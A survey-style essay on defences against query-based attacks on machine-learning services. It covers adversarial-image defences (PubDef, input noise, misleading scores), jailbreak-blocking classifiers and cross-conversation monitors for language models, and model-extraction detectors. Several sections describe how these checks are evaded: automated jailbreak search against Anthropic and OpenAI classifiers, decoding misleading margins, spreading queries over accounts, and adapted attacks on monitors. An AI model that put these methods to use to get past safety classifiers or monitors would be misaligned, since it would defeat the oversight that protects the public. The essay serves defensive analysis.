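The assumption that the attacker can't train a network also matters. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks on defended targets work better, on average, when they are built on defended models rather than undefended ones. Half of the 24 public models had some form of robust training, but none was a PubDef model. The code for PubDef is public, so someone with suitable images could train a model similar to the target and build attacks on it. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined attacker with enough money could train a private surrogate, perhaps using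 the target's answers as labels.

### What queries do to PubDef

PubDef does badly when the attacker can send queries. The next table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers after the score-based Square attack. Some of the classifiers add random noise to each query, a system-level defence that Sitawarin and colleagues borrowed to protect PubDef.

| Classifier | Noise | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
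|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| No defence | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | none | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | none | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

After 1,000 queries, PubDef alone was nearly as vulnerable as the undefended classifier. On ImageNet it kept 32.3% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for the adversarially trained model. Hiding the scores wouldn't solve the problem. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump, which doesn't use scores, needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.047 to fool PubDef on CIFAR-10, just inside the usual limit of 0.05. It needed 0.154 against the adversarially trained model.

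PubDef therefore needs to be paired with a second defence that responds well before the hundredth query. AdvQDet usually raised its first alarm within three queries and QPA within about 20 in their developers' tests, but Sitawarin and colleagues tried only noise as the second defence.

Noise protects PubDef but lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. At a noise level of 0.02, that accuracy falls by 7.2 points, and PubDef's lead over adversarial training shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.9. After 1,000 queries, the two defences are within a point of each other. Much of PubDef's appeal was that it hardly affected ordinary accuracy, which is no longer true with the noise it needs for protection.

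### How noise hides the gradient

The noise defence comes from *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021). When someone sends picture x, the system adds fresh random noise and classifies x + νv, where v is a list of random numbers from the standard bell curve and ν sets their size. With ν at 0.02, a typical pixel value moves by about five of its 255 steps, and most ordinary pictures keep their label.

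An attacker who compares two nearby queries now sees the effect of the nudge mixed with the effect of the noise. In the two-pixel example of NES, the confidence in "dog" changed at rates of 2 and −1, and nudges of 0.001 moved it by between 0.001 and 0.003. Noise of 0.02 in each pixel moves it by about

√((2 × 0.02)² + (1 × 0.02)²) ≈ 0.045,

which is at least 15 times as much. The attacker can send each query many times and average the answers, but the remaining noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. Getting it down to 0.001 would take about 2,000 repeats of every query. Nudging by 0.02 instead of 0.001 is much cheaper, because the nudges then move the confidence by 0.02 to 0.06, about as much as the noise does, without any extra queries.

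Larger nudges make the gradient estimate worse on a real classifier, so Qin and colleagues focus on the ratio between the defender's noise ν and the attacker's nudge μ. In their analysis, the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². If ν is 0.02, this expression is about 860 times its noise-free value for nudges of 0.001, but only about 15 times for nudges of 0.01.

However, the theorem gives an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs, while a defender needs a lower limit. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) also make this objection in *Dashed Line Defense*. The theorem explains why the ratio should matter, but doesn't prove that any amount of noise keeps an attacker out.

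NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when its nudges and the noise were both 0.01. Nudges of that size had also got NES past Blacklight. An attacker can therefore weaken both defences by making the nudges larger, but making them too large causes more attacks to fail. On ImageNet, raising them from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Byun, Go and Kim had proposed much the same defence a few months earlier in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021). They tested it against eight attacks and found that even slight noise neutralised most of them. Qin and colleagues objected that this kind of test overestimates how well small noise works, because it ignores attackers who respond with larger nudges.

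### Has the noise defence held up?

Qin and colleagues also tested averaging, with noise of 0.02 and a total of 10,000 queries per picture. When Square averaged over ten repeats of each query, its failure rate fell from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. They describe the effect of averaging as limited. It did little for some attacks, and it made NES slightly worse on ImageNet, where the repeats left too few queries for taking steps. But an attacker can choose Square, which succeeded on 88% of CIFAR-10 pictures with averaging.

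*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports a similar gain, with the attack's success rate rising from 57% to 74% with ten repeats. Both versions of the attack could take 1,000 steps, so the averaging version had ten times as many queries. The extra queries alone could account for the improvement, since plain Square succeeded on 79% of pictures with up to 10,000 queries in another of the paper's tests on the same kind of classifier.

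Published results for noise are hard to compare even when the settings look the same. With noise of 0.01 and 1,000 queries, Dashtbani and colleagues report a success rate of 57% for the Square attack on CIFAR-10, while *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports 80.5%. Both studies used a ResNet-18 classifier and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The rates may differ because a noisy classifier can get a picture wrong once and right the next time, so the result depends on what the researchers count as a success.

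PubDef's 79.8% comes from a test in which Sitawarin and colleagues stopped Square at 1,000 queries. They don't say whether the attack averaged answers over repeated queries. An attacker with 10,000 queries and ten repeats of each would probably do more damage.

A defender can use more noise if the classifier learns to tolerate it. Qin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier further on noisy pictures and then raised the noise to 0.05. The classifier still labelled 92.4% of ordinary pictures correctly, down from 96.6% without any defence. Square failed on 38% of pictures, compared with 12% when the same type of classifier had noise of 0.02 and no extra training. The attacker in this comparison could tune both the nudges and the number of repeats. The extra training helps, but Square still succeeded on 62% of pictures, which is a serious threat.

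### A way round misleading scores

Noise sometimes changes the label an honest customer gets, but other defences distort only the scores. One of them, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), changes the reported margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next. A score-based attacker tries to push the margin below zero, where the label flips. In its simplest form, AAA divides the margins into intervals and reverses their order within each. If the interval runs from 0 to 10, a true margin of 6 is reported as 4 and a true margin of 3 as 7, so an attacker who lowers the true margin from 6 to 3 sees it rise.

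An attacker who knows this can aim for larger margins instead. In a later version of AAA, the displayed margin follows a wave, so it is misleading in some places and truthful in others. Fu and colleagues bypassed this version with an attack that tries to lower the displayed margin until it stops making progress, then switches to raising it until that stalls too, and keeps alternating. Dashtbani and colleagues describe nearly the same attack and call it Pendulum. Pendulum raised Square's success rate against AAA on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 81%, although the average successful attack took 2,946 queries instead of 115.

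Dashed Line Defense is the repair that Fu and colleagues propose. It splits each interval into narrow bands, which alternate between two rules. With an interval of 10 and their usual setting of 0.3, a true margin m appears as 3 + 0.7m in one set of bands and as 3 − 0.3m in the other. Suppose that successively better pictures fall in alternate bands:

| True margin | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
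| Displayed margin | 7.2 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

The attacker moves from 6 to 5 because the displayed margin drops to 1.5. From there, every better picture looks worse, so the attack stalls. Switching direction doesn't help much, because the attacker may go from 5 to 3 but is just as willing to go back to 6.

Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 2,500 queries each. Besides ordinary Square and the version that switches direction, they tried two that sometimes accept a worse picture in order to escape such traps. These are the accuracies for one of their three classifiers:

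| Defence | Ordinary Square | Switching direction | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 53.8% | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| AAA, wave version | 61.7% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

The bypass seriously weakens AAA but not input noise, which has no reversed slopes to exploit. But none of the four attacks averages repeated queries, the obvious thing to try against noise, so the 53.8% may overstate how well input noise works.

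Dashed Line Defense may also be easier to undo than these results suggest. Fu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't tell which rule produced a displayed margin. In the example, however, the first rule never gives a value below 3 and the second never gives one above it. An attacker who knows the settings can see that 1.5 came from the second rule and calculate the true margin as (3 − 1.5)/0.3 = 5. A displayed margin of 5.8 came from the first rule, so the true margin is (5.8 − 3)/0.7 = 4. The same method works in every interval, but none of the four attacks used it. Keeping the settings secret would make it harder, though an attacker might be able to estimate them from enough answers.

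The adaptive test of the gradient-confusion defence of October 2026 was also weak. The defence distorts the scores in a fixed way, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated answers. On one ImageNet classifier, the ordinary Square attack succeeded on 33.8% of pictures, the averaging version on 24.0% and Pendulum on 30.1%. Both adaptive attacks did worse than the ordinary one, so the results show little about how the defence would fare against an attacker who has found a good way round it.

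Dashtbani and colleagues propose Random Logit Scaling, a defence that multiplies all the raw scores by a fresh random number for each query. Attackers can partly overcome it by repeating each query and averaging the results. With the narrowest range of random numbers tested, averaging over ten repeats raised the Square attack's success rate from 40% to 55%. With the widest range, the rate rose only from 36% to 43%, but the scores also became less reliable for customers who use them.

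None of these score defences affects attacks that read only labels.

### What an unnoticed failure is worth

Noise and misleading scores make attempts less likely to succeed, but they don't punish the ones that fail. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the defender notices with probability d and ends the attack. Otherwise the attacker tries again. Let W be the attacker's chance of eventually winning. The attacker either wins at once or fails unnoticed and is back at the start, so

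W = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)W,

which gives

W = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The table applies this to an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt and to the ImageNet results for PubDef and adversarial training. The best transfer attack cut PubDef's accuracy from 78.6% to 63.0%, so it made PubDef mislabel about 20% of the images it would otherwise have labelled correctly. For the adversarially trained model, the figure is about 43%.

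| Chance that a failure is noticed | p = 1% | PubDef, p ≈ 20% | Adversarial training, p ≈ 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 20% | 43% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 71% | 88% |
| 1% | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PubDef halves the attacker's chances when every failure is noticed. When only one failure in a hundred is noticed, the attacker nearly always wins against either model. To hold an attacker to a 25% chance of beating PubDef, the defender would have to notice about three failures in four. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding, noticing 3% of failures would be enough.

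Extra accounts also help the attacker. With p at 1% and d at 10%, an attacker with one account has a 9.2% chance of succeeding. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.092)¹⁰, or about 62%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, each with the same chance of success, p. This is most reasonable when any picture will do and the attacker uses a new one each time, and less reasonable when the attacker keeps trying the same picture. For example, if 1% of pictures are easy to attack and the rest are impossible, trying again with the same picture never helps. Transfer attacks resemble one another, so when one fails on a picture, the next will often fail too. By contrast, a query-based attacker uses each answer to improve the next attempt, so p rises as the attack goes on.

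A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time an attacker sends the same picture, but random noise makes repeated attempts more independent. If a noisy classifier gets that picture wrong 5% of the time and nobody notices the failed attempts, sending it 20 times gives a 64% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and recommends avoiding it where possible. Noise is therefore a poor addition to PubDef where one wrong answer is enough and failed attempts carry no penalty.

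The formula also assumes that the defender has the same chance of noticing each failure, whatever happened before, but real detectors consistently miss some kinds of attack. Suppose a detector catches every failure from nine attackers in ten but none from the tenth, whose method it can't recognise. If each attacker makes one attempt, it notices 90% of failures on average. With p at 1%, the formula would give each attacker about a 1.1% chance of succeeding. But nine of them have a 1% chance and the tenth is certain to succeed eventually, so the average is about 11%. Other attackers would also copy the tenth one's method.

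Strike systems also break the assumption, because each failure brings the account closer to a ban. If the seventh failure closes the account, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 6.8% chance of succeeding before the ban.

Finally, the calculation for ten accounts assumes that losing one account doesn't expose the others. If the defender can link them, the first failure it notices may end the whole attack, in which case ten accounts are no better than one.

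### Where failures get noticed

Whether a failure counts against the attacker depends on the setting, even within authentication and malware detection:

| Setting | What happens when an attempt fails | Does it count against the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition gate at a border | The gate stays shut and an officer checks the traveller | Usually |
| Malware sent to a company | The scanner blocks the file and may alert the security team | Often, but the attacker can practise elsewhere |
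| Spam filter | The message lands in a junk folder with many others | Rarely |
| Public image-labelling service | The service returns the correct label | Almost never, unless a detector is watching |
| Model on the attacker's own device | The attacker sees the failure and nobody else does | Never |

The border gate comes closest to what PubDef needs. The attacker is there in person, can't open a new account, and would look odd coming back for a second try. But gates also turn away honest travellers who have changed their hair or moved at the wrong moment. An officer may mistake a failed attack for one of these false rejections, so d is high but below 100%.

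A remote identity check can use the same kind of face recognition without this protection. Eykholt and colleagues describe a Chinese one that had no penalty for failing. Whether an attacker can try again therefore depends on what the operator does after a failure, not on whether the task is called "authentication".

The company may well notice a blocked malware file. But as with the commercial detector of explicit images, an attacker who buys the same scanner can practise on it privately and send the company only a file that gets through. The first attempt the company could notice is then likely to succeed. PubDef's assumption holds here only if nobody outside the company has access to its model.

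A spammer can open a mailbox with the same provider and check which test messages reach the inbox. The filter correctly blocks the messages that fail, but they look like the rest of the day's spam. The provider could block the sending address, which is easy to replace, or lower its trust in the sender's whole network, which would hurt the spammer more.

On a public labelling service, d is close to zero by default. A stateful detector can raise d, but only if the service closes flagged accounts, and then each false alarm makes an honest customer lose their account.

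An attacker who has the model on a phone or laptop can make as many failed attempts as they like. They may also be able to extract the weights and run a white-box attack, which reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommend PubDef only where the operator can keep the weights secret.

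## Language-model services and the case for monitoring across queries

Commercial language models refuse some requests, such as help with making chemical weapons. Attackers look for a jailbreak, an input worded so that the model helps anyway. Several companies therefore run classifiers around the model to block harmful exchanges. An attacker can send one version of a request after another and see which ones the classifier blocks, much as someone might test altered pictures against a content filter.

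### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That version judged questions and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that looks harmful only when read with the question.

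The next version, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced in January 2026, judges the two together. In tests by human attackers, this change more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks, but it took 50% more computing. Anthropic brought the cost down by splitting the work into two stages:

1. A **probe** screens every exchange. It is a simple classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally while it works on an answer, so it needs very little extra computing.
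2. A **stronger classifier** examines only the exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, and its verdict is combined with the probe's.

The first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without bothering customers.

| | First version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless queries refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
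| Universal jailbreaks found by human testers | 1 | 0 |

A universal jailbreak is one that works for many different harmful questions. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 1,700 hours of testing, people made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, a rate that Anthropic reports as 0.005 per thousand queries. That rate averages over good and bad attempts, so it doesn't show how long a systematic attacker would need to find a vulnerability.

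### 660,000 queries for $330

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack got past leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI using only information about whether each input was blocked. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's system, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against the system OpenAI used for GPT-5.

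The Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, says Anthropic's system withstood over 3,700 hours of human testing, in which testers fully succeeded once. That record appears to be the first version's, so the result doesn't show how the 2026 version would do. But the newer version also judges each conversation separately, and the attack sent more than three times as many queries as all of that version's human testers combined.

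Skill was a bigger obstacle than money. The Institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help.

The Institute concludes that better classifiers may not be enough, because the attack is a general method rather than a single flaw that a company can fix. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. A classifier that assesses each conversation separately keeps no record of the attempts it blocks, so the attacker can try again with almost no consequences. Recording those blocked attempts would provide a great deal of evidence for detecting the attack.

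The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans. The Institute says that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. If the classifier flagged one query in ten and the company closed an account after ten flags, an attack of 660,000 queries would draw 66,000 flags and use up 6,600 accounts. At the US price of $0.26 for passing a text-message check, the accounts would cost about $1,700, five times as much as the queries. That would deter some attackers, but probably not the laboratories that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes, which had 24,000 accounts.

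A fixed limit of ten flags would also penalise honest customers. If the classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, a company whose software sends 20,000 queries a day would reach the limit in one day. The share of queries flagged is a better measure than the count, since one in ten is 200 times the rate for an honest customer. To hide 66,000 flags at that honest rate, an attacker would have to send about 132 million queries, which would cost $66,000 at the same price per query. Spreading the attack thinly over new accounts would be cheaper, so the provider also needs a way to link accounts used in the same attack.

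Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed defences against this particular attack, but the Institute gives no figures for how well they work.

### What providers do across accounts

Anthropic already examines traffic beyond single conversations. Its Clio tool summarises millions of conversations and groups them by topic so that analysts can see patterns of use. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) also describes a complementary method that summarises individual users' activity to flag possible harm.

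This kind of review has caught real attackers. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against 30 targets around the world. Their software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Anthropic says it used the cases to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

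These reports show that monitoring across conversations can work, but not how often it does. They describe only the most notable attackers Anthropic caught, and nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many others went undetected.

Review after the fact may also come too late. At one query a second, 660,000 queries take about a week, which gives analysts some time. Spread over 100 accounts, each running at that rate, they take less than two hours. By the time the company closes those accounts, the attacker may have a jailbreak that also works from a new account.

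### Grouping queries by meaning

Brown and colleagues therefore built a monitor that groups queries as they arrive, and Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of it in November 2026 against automated searches for jailbreaks. An embedding model turns each query into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The query joins the closest existing group if its cosine similarity to that group is at least 0.6, and otherwise starts a new one. When a group reaches five queries, a second language model reads a sample of them and decides whether together they look like an attack. If so, the system blocks every later query that joins the group.

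The following example shows how this works. The similarities are invented.

| Query | Similarity to closest group | Check on the query alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request, wording 1 | – | block | Blocked; starts group A |
| Question about tax forms | 0.1 | allow | Answered; starts group B |
| Forbidden request, wordings 2 to 4 | 0.9 | block | Blocked; join group A |
| Forbidden request, wording 5 | 0.8 | block | Blocked; group A now has five queries, and the second model judges it an attack |
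| Forbidden request, wording 6 | 0.8 | allow | Blocked because of group A |
| Honest question on the same subject | 0.7 | allow | Blocked because of group A |

The sixth wording gets past the ordinary classifier, but by then the system has blocked the group. The attacker also learns nothing more, because every further version gets the same answer. As with Blacklight's shared table, changing accounts doesn't help.

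Sabolić and colleagues tested the monitor with 35 harmful requests. Without the monitor, the Institute's attack succeeded on 77% of them, and another automated attack, PAIR, on 80%. With the monitor, these rates fell to 0% and 9%. The team included three researchers from the Institute, which had recommended this kind of monitoring nine months earlier.

However, attacks that the team adapted to the monitor succeeded on up to 100% of the requests. The first result therefore resembles Blacklight's perfect score against attacks that were not adapted to it. Sabolić and colleagues note that they built the monitor from general-purpose models rather than classifiers trained for the task, and that a system that links queries differently may not have the same weaknesses.

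The monitor also blocked 3.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 0.35% for the classifier alone. On a service that receives a million harmless queries a day, it would block about 35,000 of them instead of 3,500. Better instructions for the second model might lower this rate, but the team left that for later work.

### Why text is harder than images

Unlike Blacklight, a detector for text can't require a near-exact match, because two requests can have the same meaning without sharing a single important word. A detector that compares wording would therefore miss many attacks. One that compares meaning has to accept looser matches, and its designers have to define what counts as the same meaning. Two questions about a virus might come from one attacker or from two unrelated people, such as a student and a nurse.

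Similar requests are also much more common in ordinary use. Thousands of people ask a language model to improve a covering letter, and a whole class may ask about the same homework. Similarity alone is poor evidence of an attack, so the monitor uses a second model to judge what a group of similar requests is about.

That second model creates a privacy problem, because it has to read queries from different customers. Blacklight needs to store only hashes, but this monitor has to keep at least some of the text, which may include medical questions or a company's unpublished code. Some providers offer business customers zero-retention terms, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts after answering them. Unless the contract makes an exception for safety checks, the monitor has no earlier queries to compare. Keeping only the embeddings would let the monitor group queries, but the second model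 would have no text to read.

### Harmful tasks split into harmless parts

Some attackers split a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, then combine the answers. The classifier may block none of them, in which case there are no flags to count. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested an early monitor that looked for clusters of harmful queries across conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but split tasks still often got past it.

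Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for this problem. It gives each conversation a suspicion score, then adds up the highest scores within a group, so several mildly suspicious conversations can together trigger a review. They tested it on simulated traffic in which a weaker model directed a stronger one through hacking exercises, using a separate account for each part.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
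|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for 99% of requests, because it rarely called the second model. But an attack counted as caught if the system refused even one harmful request, and as with Blacklight, one refusal doesn't necessarily stop an attacker.

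The advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and on a real service attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100.

The strongest support for the Institute's recommendation came from a two-month exercise in which six testers with full knowledge of the monitor made more than 100,000 attacks. The monitor was designed for split tasks, but it also became better at flagging ordinary jailbreaks as related activity built up in other sessions. The testers tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak, even after changing user names. Longer activity within a single conversation improved detection only up to a point.

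*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a checklist for each user instead of grouping similar text. Experts list the components that a particular kind of attack requires, and a language model records which of them each session produced. If an attack needs four components, a session that produced the first is recorded as 1000 and one that produced the third as 0010. The system combines these into 1010, which shows that the user has two of the four. It raises an alarm once the user has a large enough share of the components, and repeating a session or adding harmless ones doesn't change that share. The system also has less need to keep old conversations, since the checklist already records which components they produced.

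In a test with 336 scenarios, judging each session separately caught 45% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75%. About 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct, but that share would be much lower in real traffic, where attacks are rarer. Magnet recognises only attacks that experts have described in advance, and Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses one account.

### Accounts that nobody can link

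Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose three new accounts each request one part of a harmful task, and each part also has innocent uses. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the answers on another computer. The service receives exactly the same queries in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them by analysing the queries and must either refuse innocent people or let some attacks succeed.

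Sun and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how honest users behave. If honest users who make these requests keep recognisable accounts while attackers always use new ones, the service can treat a new account as a warning sign, but this sign is useless if many honest users are new too. Even when the sign works at first, an attacker who can keep trying and see which requests get through will eventually succeed, provided the service rarely refuses honest users.

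The test used 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. A defence was allowed to refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Each of the ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests. On kinds of task the defences had not seen before, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

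*TwinGate* (2026) compares each query with the history of all users' queries, so it doesn't rely on accounts. This can help it find requests that serve the same purpose, but Sun and colleagues' argument still applies because the history doesn't show who will combine the answers.

The proof is less discouraging for defence against the Institute's attack, because it concerns requests that honest people also make, whereas an attacker searching for a jailbreak sends hundreds of thousands of versions of a request that the classifier is meant to block. A defender may be able to recognise that pattern without knowing who sent the queries, although the adapted attacks of Sabolić and colleagues show that attackers can hide it from at least one kind of monitor.

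Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities more reliably, making new identities costly or controlling how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks would reduce privacy and exclude some honest users, and they work poorly when someone resells access. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. An API is the interface through which software sends queries to a model.

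A reseller's account can carry queries from many people, and one person can buy access from several resellers. A per-user checklist like Magnet's would mix the activity of strangers, or record only a fraction of what an attacker has obtained. An identity check would identify the reseller instead of the person who wrote the query, and a ban would barely hinder that person if the reseller had other accounts. Grouping queries by meaning still works on resold traffic, but only if the queries reach the provider, which they don't when attackers run an open model on their own computers.

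## Copying a model through its interface

An attacker can also copy a service's model by sending it thousands of inputs, recording the answers and training a substitute model on the pairs. This is model extraction, which people usually call distillation when it involves language models. The queries don't need to resemble each other, whereas someone building an adversarial example or a jailbreak has to keep trying versions of one picture or request. Each extraction query can also be harmless on its own.

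Some attackers copy a model so that they can stop paying for the original, while others want a copy on which to practise attacks. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), researchers first formalised model extraction in 2016, and by 2017 they were using substitute models to craft adversarial examples that also worked against the original.

### Practising on a private copy

An attacker who has copied the model can run white-box attacks on the copy and fail as often as necessary. The service cannot count these failures, because it receives only the queries used to train the copy, which it answers correctly, and later the finished adversarial example.

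An attacker who practises on a copy is therefore more likely to succeed on the first attempt that the defender could notice. If the defender notices every failure and practice raises the chance of success on that attempt from 20% to 80%, the attacker is four times as likely to win. PubDef's developers excluded this case by assuming that attackers can't train their own models.

How much an attacker gains depends on how closely the copy matches the original. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied classifiers of handwritten digits with one to five layers, then built adversarial examples on the copies. When the copy had the same design as the original, these examples fooled the one-layer classifier 99.4% of the time but the five-layer one only 15.5%, even with changes of up to 64 of the 255 brightness steps. The examples did worse in 19 of 20 pairings with different designs.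 Labels alone were enough to train an accurate copy, but confidence scores made its adversarial examples more likely to work on the original, so hiding the scores gives some protection here too.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

Juuti and colleagues also built PRADA, an early detector of extraction. Attackers at the time usually started with a few real pictures and generated many more from them. One method took every picture collected and moved each pixel value by a tenth of its full range, in the direction that most increased the copy's error. This doubled the collection each round, but each new picture was nearly the same distance from the picture it was made from. A digit image has 784 pixel values, so that distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, or slightly less if some values reach the end of their range.

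PRADA looks for such regularities in each customer's queries:

1. It takes the label the classifier gives to a new query and measures the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same label.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes the extreme ones and tests how well the rest fit a bell curve.
3. It raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

The developers reasoned that distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and expected honest customers' queries to do the same. They measured the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

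W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance and the aᵢ are fixed weights derived from the bell curve. W is close to 1 for a good fit. An attack that produces hundreds of distances near 2.8 creates a spike, and W falls.

The table gives the number of queries each attack made before PRADA raised an alarm. A higher threshold is stricter.

| Attack | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Traffic signs, 0.87 | Traffic signs, 0.94 |
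|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed steps | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Larger steps in several directions | 130 | missed | 440 |
| Changes of colour | – | 550 | 440 |
| Random points, then searches for the boundary | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |

The first three attacks began with real pictures, 100 for digits and about 430 for traffic signs. PRADA usually caught them soon after they switched to generated pictures. It missed one attack on traffic signs because the larger steps happened to produce distances like those between real photographs. The stricter threshold caught that attack but caused many false alarms in a test that simulated a car photographing each sign 30 times as it approached.

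Detection is also less useful against model copying than against an unfinished adversarial example. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) points out that detection can't protect a model by itself and only informs the owner. If the company closes the account, the attacker still has every answer collected so far.

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten dummy queries for each useful one. They called this a lower bound because they only chose suitable distances and didn't create pictures to match them, and simple ways of creating such pictures failed. But PRADA keeps a separate record for each customer and ignores the first 100 queries. An attack on the traffic-sign classifier took 6,680 queries, which an attacker could divide among 67 accounts so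 that none exceeded 100. Verifying those accounts by text message would cost about $17 at the US price.

### Queries that look like ordinary data

PRADA was designed on the assumption that the attacker has few real pictures, but anyone who wants to copy a photograph classifier can download millions. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is unsuitable against KnockoffNets, an attack that sends real pictures from another collection, because the distances between these pictures are much like those between honest queries.

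Two later detectors look for other patterns. SEAT searches for unusually similar pairs of queries, and MMD compares a whole batch with ordinary traffic. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both, along with PRADA, on two attacks against language models. One attack took its 1,000 queries from a pool of ordinary prompts and public test questions. The other started with three questions and generated the rest from templates and follow-ups. The detectors checked the queries in batches of 50.

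| Detector | Ordinary queries: attack batches flagged | Generated queries: attack batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

The false alarm rates come from only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% rate represents a single mistake. The batches were also half as long as the record PRADA was designed to wait for. The contrast between the two attacks is much stronger evidence, since MMD and SEAT each caught all 20 batches from the attack that used generated queries and at most one from the attack that used ordinary queries.

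Copies trained on ordinary queries weren't consistently worse than copies trained on generated queries. With one pair of models, the copy trained on ordinary queries averaged 61% on six standard tests, against 59% for the copy trained on generated queries. With another pair, the averages were 58% and 63%. These scores don't show how much the attacker gained, because the copies started as capable language models and, with the first pair, using 10,000 ordinary queries instead of 100 barely changed the average.

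### Groups of accounts that move together

A provider could look for groups of accounts that ask about the same things. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built such a monitor for cases where payment and network records don't link the accounts. Each week, the monitor compares the topics of each account's queries with the previous four weeks of traffic, then looks for accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction.

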